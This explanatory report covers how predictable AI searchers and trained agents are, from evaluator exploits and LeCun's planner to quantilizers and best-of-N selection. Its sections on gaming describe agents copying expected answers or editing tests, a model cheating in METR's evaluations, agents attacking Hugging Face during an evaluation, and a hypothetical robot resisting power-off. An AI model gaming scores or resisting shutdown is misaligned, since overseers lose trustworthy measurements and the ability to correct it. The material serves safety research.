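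Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested how well repairing an evaluator prevents exploits. One language-model agent tried to get full marks without doing the task, a second changed the evaluator to block whatever the first had found, and a third checked that an honest solution still passed. After many rounds, a stronger model tried to carry out exploits that other teams had reported. Its success rate fell from 62% before the repairs to 0% after them on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks.

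The difference probably arises because the repaired KernelBench tasks all use the same evaluator, so one good repair protects every task, while Terminal Bench has separate tests for each task. The repairs also worked fairly well against attackers more capable than the model that made them. When the stronger model had to invent its own exploits, its success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench.

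Repairing an evaluator can also introduce new errors. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked each repair against only one reference solution, and the repaired evaluator rejected a legitimate way of loading code.

Fixing flaws one at a time works less well against a search than against accidental errors in ordinary use. Suppose an evaluator has ten flaws, each of which is exploited by one candidate in a million. A search through a million independent candidates has a chance of over 99.99% of finding at least one exploit. After the designers fix five flaws, the chance is still 99.3%, and after nine it is 63%. If they then run a search ten times as long, the chance returns to over 99.99%, even with only one flaw left.

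Before its announcement, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, but the results it published still contained exploits. Zhong and colleagues found one task with three independent exploits, so blocking one left two, and they observed that each repair tended to bring out the next exploit. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that the evaluator in competitions with public evaluation code had accepted even physically impossible scores.

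Vinge's principle applies to a system's exploits as well as its good moves. To predict an exploit, a designer would have to find a candidate that scores higher than every sound solution, which is the same problem the system is searching to solve.

KernelBench calculates a speed-up by dividing the reference program's time by the candidate's time, and designers expect a search to reduce the candidate's time. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, one agent instead made the reference program slower and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. This exploit is obvious in hindsight, since a fraction also grows when its numerator does. Yet agents that could read the evaluator's code used it only twice, and agents that couldn't see the code never used it in 49 attempts.

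Designers can sometimes block a whole class of exploits without foreseeing any particular one. For example, restricting AlphaEvolve to step functions rules out every exploit that relies on a function's values between the evaluator's sample points.

Designers may be able to predict what an exploit will do without predicting how it will work. Gallego repeated the run in which Opus had tuned its kernel for d = 2. The new kernel used different code to recognise the measured setting but lost almost exactly as much speed in the held-out one, where the two kernels ran at 0.890 and 0.894 times the starting speed.

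## Is a system with a written objective more predictable than one that learned its goals?

The searchers discussed so far all follow an objective that somebody wrote down, but most AI agents in use in 2026 do not. Their developers start with a large language model, which has learned to predict human text, and train it further until it gives useful answers and completes tasks. Its code contains no written goal, so people have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

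Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks developers should build planners with written objectives instead.

### LeCun's planner

LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI. LeCun (2023) set it out in slides for a talk. It works as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
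2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the state they would lead to.
3. A task objective measures how far the predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which the system cannot alter, add a cost if the state is unsafe.
4. The planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a kitchen robot of this kind has a guardrail that penalizes fast arm movements near people. If the robot still moves too fast for comfort, its designers can increase the penalty, and the robot will move more slowly in its next plan. To change the same habit in a trained agent, they would have to retrain it and then test whether the habit was gone.

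In slides for a later talk, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He discussed the design again in a published conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He said that with a world model, a user can specify a target state and let an optimisation procedure find the actions that lead to it. Developers of language models, he said, instead have to train for every situation the model may encounter, and an unusual question can make a system that seemed brilliant produce nonsense.

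LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that develops world models. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he told a conference in June that this approach could lead to systems that anticipate the outcomes of their own actions, but that applications would take more than a year to arrive. For now, the safety claim is based on the design rather than on experience with a working product.

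The blog post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that such a planner would also be easier to interpret. If it did something strange, engineers could look up which predicted state had made that action score best on its objective, provided they understood how the world model represents states. This would help them explain the action, but they could have predicted it only by running the search.

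### Byrnes's reply

The planner can look only a limited number of steps ahead, so it needs an estimate of what will happen afterwards. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes LeCun's solution, which divides the cost into two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine. The critic is a trained network that predicts the intrinsic cost of future states, much as AlphaGo's value network predicts the winner.

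LeCun's 2022 paper on the design suggested that the intrinsic cost could include hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure at the joy of nearby people. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a programmer can write the hunger term by reading the battery level, but nobody knows how to write code that measures joy.

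Byrnes guesses that designers would use human judgements instead. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. The designers would train a network to reproduce a weighted average of these ratings, then freeze it inside the cost module. The network would be immutable, as LeCun requires, but it would not be a written objective, because nobody could tell by reading it how it would rate a new scene.

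Byrnes points out that such a planner would rely on two networks in situations unlike their training data, because the critic also has to judge unfamiliar plans. The search makes this worse because it looks for whatever the networks rate most highly. In one of his examples, the robot edits films of happy people and finds that certain odd textures produce an abnormally high score.

A critic can mislead a search even if its errors are random. Suppose a planner compares plans that are all equally good, and the critic scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The planner picks the plan with the best score. On average, that score is too favorable by 1.5 points if there are 10 plans, 3.2 points if there are 1,000 and 4.9 points if there are a million.

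Byrnes also objects to some of the terms that are easy to write. A robot with a hunger term has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power, and so to gain control over them. Anyone could read this robot's objective, but the plans it leads to would be hard to foresee.

The film example doesn't quite fit LeCun's design. In the passages Byrnes quotes from the paper, the intrinsic cost receives a state of the world from the perception module or the world model, so an odd texture could change the score only by changing that state. The frozen network could still misjudge an unfamiliar state, though, and if the world model kept learning, the meaning of the numbers it passed to the network could gradually change.

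A broader answer is that engineers will find and fix such faults. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the risk to that of aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. Byrnes doubts that engineers could simply patch this fault even if they could reproduce it, because nobody knows how to make networks reliable on unfamiliar inputs that a search has selected. Experience with KataGo supports him, since new adversaries beat all three defences that researchers tried.

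His objection is much weaker for guardrails that a program can compute exactly, such as a limit on the force of a robot's arm. LeCun's planner would be most transparent for objectives like these and least transparent for objectives that depend on how people feel.

### Which parts are written and which are learned

The two designs differ only in degree. A chess tablebase applies its written objective exactly on every move and has no learned parts. AlphaGo has a written reward for winning, but during a game it relies on a learned value network.

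Suppose DeepMind had changed AlphaGo's written objective from winning to winning by as many points as possible. The rollouts, which play each simulated game to its end, could have used the new rule immediately. But the value network, which supplied the other half of each evaluation, would have kept estimating the chance of winning until DeepMind retrained it.

Written scores also play a large part in training language models. When a model's output is a program or a mathematical proof, developers can run or check it and then train the model to produce more outputs that pass. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. Some developers also use an evaluator after training. The model generates many candidates, and a separate network chooses the best. LeCun calls this a very primitive kind of search.

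A planner searches through possible actions and scores them for each decision. A trained agent that doesn't search this way has only the habits that earned high scores in training, so changing the scoring afterwards doesn't change what it does.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Even if the score was correct in every training example, a system can learn habits that amount to a different goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over obstacles.

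This differs from specification gaming, where the written objective fails to capture the intended one. In CoinRun the two matched, but the agent had learned something else that happened to earn the same reward.

Watching the agent in more training levels would not have exposed the problem. Let g₁ be the goal of reaching the coin and g₂ the goal of reaching the right-hand end. An observer who sees the agent take action a in each of several situations s should update the odds between the two goals like this:

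P(g₁ | behaviour) / P(g₂ | behaviour) = P(g₁) / P(g₂) × Π [ P(a | s, g₁) / P(a | s, g₂) ]

When both goals lead to the same action, the factor for that situation is 1, so a million more levels with the coin at the end would not change the odds. But a single level with the coin elsewhere could shift them by a factor of about seven, if one goal gives the observed action a probability of 88% and the other gives it 12%.

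The designers must think of a wrong goal the agent might have learned before they can choose an informative test. A written objective spares them this work only if the system doesn't use a learned substitute for it. A critic trained on the same CoinRun levels could wrongly learn that the right-hand end is valuable, and a planner that relied on that critic would run past the coin too.

### How predictable are language models?

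A trained agent may be more predictable if it learned its habits from people. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may often do what a person would do, and people have plenty of practice at predicting one another. LeCun's planner has no leaning towards human behaviour and will choose whichever sequence of actions best satisfies its written objective.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured the resemblance by how much probability each model gave to people's actual responses, using transcripts from behavioural experiments on 208,021 participants. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made almost every model worse at predicting these responses. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models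 trained to reason step by step. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the gap has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5 among the instruction-trained Qwen models.

Developers generally use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so the 0.14 figure is some evidence that reinforcement learning reduces familiarity. However, Binz and colleagues did not isolate its effect from that of other kinds of training. They also found that training a model on human responses made it better at predicting people in new experiments, so further training can instead increase familiarity.

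A model can be less human-like without being harder to predict. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, with and without post-training, on more than 10,000 human decisions. In games with several rounds of bargaining or persuasion, where people retaliate and return favours, the versions without post-training predicted people better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. The post-trained versions did better in one-shot textbook games and choices between lotteries. The researchers conclude that post-training pulls models towards the answer that theory recommends. An observer who knows the theory could use it to predict the model, but this is harder when the observer can't work out the best answer.

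Both studies measured how well models predict people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and guessed its answer to a variation on that question. They guessed more accurately if they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, though the gain depended strongly on how the researchers had varied the question. Predicting a model's answer from one's own reaction is risky because, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), small changes of wording that alter the meaning don't affect models' answers the way they affect people's.

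Records of other models' behaviour can also help. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to predict how 12 models would behave in nine evaluations, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. Each evaluation measured how often a model did something, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, in a range of situations. The predictors had to forecast which situations produced higher rates, and a correlation of 1 would be a perfect forecast.

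| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's description of its own behaviour | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model what it would do was almost useless for predicting its actions. Models also estimated that they would behave harmfully about 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general.

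The correlations behind the average of 0.53 vary widely. Other models' records predicted which situations would lead to reward hacking with a correlation of 0.89, but in two evaluations of whether agents break the policies they have been told to follow, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.38. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliable variation in such tasks is specific to each model, so experience with earlier models may be of little help in predicting how a new one will behave in long tasks.

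Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had more success by looking for consistency within a model. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then predicted its other answers. For a yes/no decision they used

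log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β describe how the model responds to that question. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were less consistent and harder to predict.

This finding is compatible with Vinge's principle, despite appearing to contradict it, because the setting is very different from a chess game. The models chose among a few options that depended on one uncertain fact, and the observer had already seen their other answers about the same case. A stronger model can be more consistent in such choices and still produce long plans that nobody foresees.

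Researchers may also be able to automate the forecasting. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a network that learns to forecast a reasoning model's behaviour from one example of its reasoning. The training labels come from querying the model. The network successfully forecast local properties of behaviour that researchers would otherwise measure by running the model many times.

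### Gaming by trained agents

Trained agents also game their scores when they can see how the scoring works. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with most of the test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could solve the problem, copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. The researchers kept some other tests hidden.

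Nine of the problems were ambiguous. In one, a vast number of pairs were correct for a certain input, but the tests accepted only (20250126, 1), so a program that solved the problem without using the expected answer had practically no chance of passing. The table shows how often agents wrote in or looked up the expected answers, and how often they submitted a heuristic, a shortcut that might pass the tests but does not solve the general problem.

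| Agent | Copied answers, 145 clear problems | Heuristic, 145 clear problems | Copied answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0% | 2 |

Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, and newer models have replaced all three. But the difference between clear and ambiguous problems suggests that an observer can sometimes predict when an agent will game a test, namely when honest work can't pass it. In three cases, a heuristic from Claude Code passed even the hidden tests because the original problem had poorly chosen test cases.

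In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, published an account of cheating in agent evaluations. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or could have known better. This definition suits measurement, because an unintended solution makes the score misleading regardless of how it came about. In one of NIST's examples, the testing company Scale AI found that models were looking up benchmark answers online, and blocking the site that hosted many of the answers reduced performance by about 15%.

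NIST also cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made versions of benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Gabor and colleagues, however, found no clear trend in gaming over time, and among Anthropic's reasoning models it became less common as capability rose. They caution that gaming may have shifted to harder tasks than the ones they used.

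Gaming can make it hard to tell how capable an agent is. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The 71-hour estimate has a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts with cheating left no data on several of the long tasks.

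METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. An observer can't tell good behaviour from well-hidden misbehaviour if both look the same in every test, as with the two goals in CoinRun.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, they seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. In an interview with Fortune, LeCun blamed rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, meaning test environments that failed to isolate them (Constantin, *'I think he's completely deluded'*, 2026). Better isolation would limit the damage an agent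 can do, but it would not help anyone predict what the agent will try.

A planner whose written objective was to pass the same evaluation could also have searched for weaknesses in the scorer, but its designers could at least have read the objective that made those weaknesses useful. With a trained agent, designers have to infer from its behaviour whether it was pursuing the score, the user's request or something else that training had rewarded.

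| What an observer wants to foresee | Planner with a written objective | Agent trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Can read and edit the written parts, but must test any learned cost or critic | Must infer it, and several goals may fit the same behaviour |
| Next action | Hard to predict once the planner is stronger than the observer, except where one choice is obvious | Partly predictable in short, familiar tasks, but often not in long ones |
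| Outcome | Predictable if the planner is competent in that situation and its learned parts are accurate there | Predictable only if the agent is competent and its learned goal still matches the intended one |
| Type of failure | Exploits errors in the costs or the critic, in ways that are hard to foresee | Games visible scores, especially when honest work can't pass, or skilfully pursues the wrong goal in new situations |

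## Can a strong search be kept to moves people would expect?

Designers can add a bias towards human behaviour, which a planner otherwise lacks, by penalising the search for choosing actions that people would rarely choose or by limiting how often it chooses them.

### Predictable and legible motion

Roboticists have studied a physical version of this problem, in which a person working beside a robot arm has to guess what it will do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work out the goal from the motion.

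The movement people expect from a robot when they know its goal can differ from the movement that would make its goal clear to someone who doesn't. Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot's hand starts 50 cm back from the midpoint between them and reaches for the right-hand cup. Someone who knows the goal would expect the shortest path, a straight line. Halfway along that line, the hand is only 5 cm to the right of centre and could still be heading for either cup. If it swings out to 15 cm right of centre instead, the left-hand cup becomes a much less likely target.

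We can quantify this with the formula for inferring goals from noisy planning. Let the value of a path be minus its length in centimetres, with β = 0.3 and both cups equally likely at first. At the halfway point, an observer gives the right-hand cup a 75% probability on the straight path and 95% on the wide one. But an observer who knew the goal from the start would consider the wide path, which is 7% longer, only a third as likely as the straight one.

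Dragan and colleagues modelled both inferences by assuming that observers expect efficient motion. Their experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict, and supported the models. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) then planned exaggerated movements to reveal the robot's goal, but limited how far a movement could depart from the expected one. Novice users found the goal easier to read within that limit. Movements beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

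A written objective makes legibility less important because the observer can read the goal, but the observer still needs a way to predict the system's actions. When a robot reaches for a cup, an efficient motion is predictable because anyone can see the shortest path. In chess, the best move is often one that nobody expects, so designers need a separate model of what people would expect.

### Penalising unexpected moves

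Such a model is called an anchor policy. For chess it could be Maia, the network trained on human games. It gives each move a a probability τ(a), and the search pays a penalty when its own move probabilities, π(a), depart from these. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the search always plays one particular move, the divergence is ln(1/τ), where τ is the probability that people play that move. This is 1.2 for a move people play 30% of the time and 9.2 for one they play once in 10,000 times.

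An anchored search chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ)

where Q(a) is the move's value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't help, so Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every move. Solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

If the anchor gives every move the same probability, this is the formula for predicting a noisy planner, with β = 1/λ.

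Suppose the search compares a move that people play once in 10,000 times with one they play 30% of the time. The anchor makes the common move 3,000 times as likely. For the two to be equally likely, the rare move's value must be higher by λ × ln(3000), or about 8λ. If Q is the chance of winning and λ = 0.01, that is eight percentage points. If the rare move were five points better, the search would play it about once for every 20 times it played the common move. If it were ten points better, the search would play it about seven times as often as the common move. To be equally likely at λ = 0.1, the rare move would have to be 80 points better, and at λ = 0.001, less than one point better.

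### The anchor in ordinary tree search

The tree search in AlphaGo and its successors already contains an anchor, although its designers didn't set out to build one. It is the bonus that favours moves the policy network rates as likely. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the resulting shares of visits approximate the π that maximises

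Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ_N KL(τ‖π), with λ_N = c √N / (A + N)

Here τ is the policy network's output, N is the number of simulations, A is the number of legal moves and c is a constant that scales the bonus. With 30 legal moves and c = 1, λ_N is 0.088 after 50 simulations, 0.034 after 800 and 0.001 after a million. The anchor's strength therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the choice of move depends increasingly on the values the search has found. To keep a longer search equally close to the anchor, designers have to increase c.

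The two distributions have also swapped places inside the KL divergence, which makes the penalty for strange moves much smaller. The penalty now weights each move by how often the anchor plays it, so it is large mainly when the search neglects popular moves. Grill and colleagues show that the solution is π(a) = λ_N τ(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the 1-in-10,000 move and its 30% rival each receive about half the visits, the formula implies that the odd move's advantage is only about 0.6 λ_N, compared with 8λ under the first penalty. A low prior therefore does little to stop the search from choosing a move like AlphaGo's move 37 once it has found that the move is better.

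In AlphaZero and Leela, the anchor is the policy network rather than a model of human play, and it changes because each round of training fits it to the latest searches. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models, shows how quickly such changes can add up under the first kind of penalty. If developers train a model for several rounds and anchor each round to the latest version, the best policy is the same as after one round with λ divided by the number of rounds, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(Q/λ) again. Ten rounds at λ = 0.1 therefore allow as much departure from the original model as one round at λ = 0.01.

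### Engines anchored to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested short searches anchored to networks trained on human games. They used Maia networks for chess and, for Go, a network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. They ran 50 simulations per move with different values of c, where a higher c means a stronger anchor, and measured how often the program's first choice matched the move a person had played.

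| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the programs slightly better at predicting people's moves and also much stronger. Some settings that improved the predictions won more than 90% of the games in 1,000-game matches against the same network without search, a gap of at least 380 Elo points. Search probably improves the predictions because good players also look ahead. For chess players rated about 1100, who presumably look less far ahead, the best setting raised accuracy only from 51.1% to 51.3%.

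Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with Allie, their network trained on whole human games. They let it search longer in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer, averaging 50 simulations per move. Over several weeks, different versions of Allie and Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a level of 2136 without search and 2528 with it. Its agreement with human moves barely changed, from 55.7% without search to 55.9% with it.

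Diplomacy is a harder case because it has seven players, who compete but also need each other's support to make progress. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Jacob and colleagues used a version in which the players can't talk. With λ = 0.1, their anchored search predicted human orders about as well as the anchor alone did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the anchor when it played against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than an unanchored search and predicted human orders about 6% better.

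The anchored search also did best in games among a mixed group of eight programs, with an average score of 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for one of the unanchored searches and 7.9% for the human imitator. The lead over the unanchored search is too small to be conclusive, since each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. But familiar play plausibly helps in Diplomacy, where a player benefits from acting as the others expect.

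None of these programs is easy to predict move by move. The best chess setting still chose a different move from the human player's 46% of the time. The largest ChessBench network predicts Stockfish's moves more accurately than any of these networks predicts people's. Even an engine that played exactly like a person would often choose a reasonable move other than the one an observer expected. The anchor mostly removes moves that hardly anyone would consider.

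### Quantilizers

A KL penalty doesn't forbid any move. If a move's score is high enough, the search will play it however strange it is, and a score can be high because the evaluator is wrong. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that sets a firm limit. A q-quantilizer works as follows:

1. It starts from an anchor distribution over actions, for example how likely a person is to take each one.
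2. It ranks the actions by their expected score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the anchor's probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the anchor's probabilities.

The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so their probabilities are divided by q to make them add up to 1. This means no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the anchor. With q = 0.01, an action that people take once in 10,000 times has at most a 1% chance, even if its score is infinite.

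The same factor limits the harm. Suppose each action does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the written objective leaves out. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the anchor's. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the anchor's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm can guarantee a better expected score.

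The case for relying on the anchor is that people are better at avoiding certain mistakes than at listing them. The intuition in *When to use quantilization* is that a teacher may forget to mention a possible failure in the reward function, but probably rarely makes that mistake themselves.

### How hard to select when the score has a flaw

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example that can be used to compare these rules. A language model gives one of three answers. Two are ordinary, with a probability of 49% each, and the third is a "hack" with a probability of 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the evaluator scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. The table applies each rule to these numbers.

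| Rule | Chance of the hack | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.05 | 5% | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild selection improves on the unselected model because the evaluator is right about the two common answers, but strong selection is worse than none because it concentrates on the one answer the evaluator gets wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind and calls it Goldilocks' Law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a flawed score causes a catastrophe, but an agent under tight enough constraints can use the same score to do better than the status quo.

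To choose how strong the search should be, designers need to know how common exploits are. If a fraction f of the anchor's actions are exploits with top scores, a quantilizer picks one with probability f/q, or always if f is larger than q. Even if designers inspect 1,000 candidates and find no exploits, f could still be about 0.3%, which at q = 0.01 gives a 30% chance of picking one.

The size of scoring errors also matters. Errors are heavy-tailed if enormous ones are rare but not negligibly so. Suppose ordinary scores lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate with an anchor probability of one in a million mistakenly scores 10,000. A KL-penalised search will favour this candidate unless λ is above about 720, and a penalty that strong would give ordinary score differences almost no influence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives the candidate a probability of 0.01% however large the error is. *Chasing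 the Tail*, a study of language-model training, also places the main problem among the highest scores, where the evaluator can't reliably tell excellent answers from very good ones.

### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N sampling is the closest relative of a quantilizer in common use. Developers draw N answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if the model produces it at least once in N attempts, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its probability in a single attempt. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a 0.01-quantilizer. *The Tail and the Judge* (2026), a doctoral thesis, observes that results in reinforcement learning increasingly come from selecting among many attempts. It argues that selection fails if none of the candidates is worth choosing or if the judge is wrong where it matters.

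Keeping N small can mean only a modest loss of quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a model in which the answers' true quality follows a normal distribution. Even a perfect judge gains only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations by picking the best of N answers. Going from a thousand answers to a million raises the limit on any rare answer's probability a thousandfold, but increases the average gain in quality by only about half. The paper recommends pessimistic selection, which broadly means marking down answers whose scores are uncertain.

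Developers can also choose N from data. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) compares two ways to do this. One picks the N with the highest estimated value, but errors in the estimates can make the result worse than using no selection. The other picks the N with the highest lower bound on its plausible improvement, and uses a single sample if the data don't support any improvement. The second method protects against a bad choice of N, provided the data measure what the developers want.

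### What the restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback is lost discoveries. MIRI acknowledges that an agent that avoids extraordinary strategies gives up some of the benefits of intelligence along with the risks. An anchor built from mathematicians' habits would have given AlphaEvolve's record-breaking irregular function a probability close to zero. Even dividing that probability by a q of one in a million would have left the function too unlikely to find. The restriction also weakens game engines. Allie with a short search plays at about grandmaster level, far below the strongest engines.

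This approach also needs an anchor, which may not exist for new tasks. People have played millions of recorded chess games, but nobody has a comparable record of how people would run a new kind of power grid. A network trained on human behaviour will still produce probabilities for an unfamiliar situation, but they may mean little. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an anchor that predicts what a trusted person would do by weighing up many hypotheses about that person. They proved that a KL penalty towards such an anchor doesn't reliably control an advanced agent. One explanation is that a predictor unsure of what the person would do has to leave some probability on many strange actions, so the agent's penalty for choosing them is small. Current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but the researchers fine-tuned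 a language model and found signs that the theory may matter in practice. They suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", but this is so far only theoretical.

A quantilizer can also make disastrous actions that people rarely take more likely. If people take a disastrous action once in 1,000 times and it scores well, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it 10% of the time. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad results.

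Ordinary steps can also add up to a harmful plan. Selling a block of shares is normal for a trader, but selling one at every opportunity all day could crash the market. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each of ten steps separately, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the anchor, so the limit no longer protects anyone. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of actions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent, and a crash caused by many small sales would presumably break that assumption. Designers could instead apply the limit to whole plans, but they would then need to estimate how likely people are to carry out each one, which is much harder than estimating the probability of a single step.

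Some developers of language models have decided that keeping a model close to its starting point restricts it too much. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the most advanced language models were trained with a KL penalty for diverging from a model that predicts text. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two training methods from 2025 that work without one. The developers of one method removed the penalty deliberately and argued that a model may move far from its starting point if this improves its reasoning. The 2026 paper recommends improving the score and treats the penalty as a last resort, because the penalty limits the damage a wrong score can do without correcting the score.

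## Can an unforeseen plan be checked before it is used?

Keeping an AI system's search close to human habits steers it away from solutions that people would never have tried. The alternative is to let the system search freely and check each result before using it. This is practical when checking a solution takes much less work than finding it.

### Certificates

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, takes 169 divisions, but checking the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. The factors serve as a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer quick to verify.

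Factoring a large number takes far more computation than checking the factors. In 2020 a team of researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in well under a second. The person checking the product doesn't need to know how the search worked. They can therefore recognise a correct answer from a stronger searcher even though, under Vinge's principle, they couldn't have predicted it.

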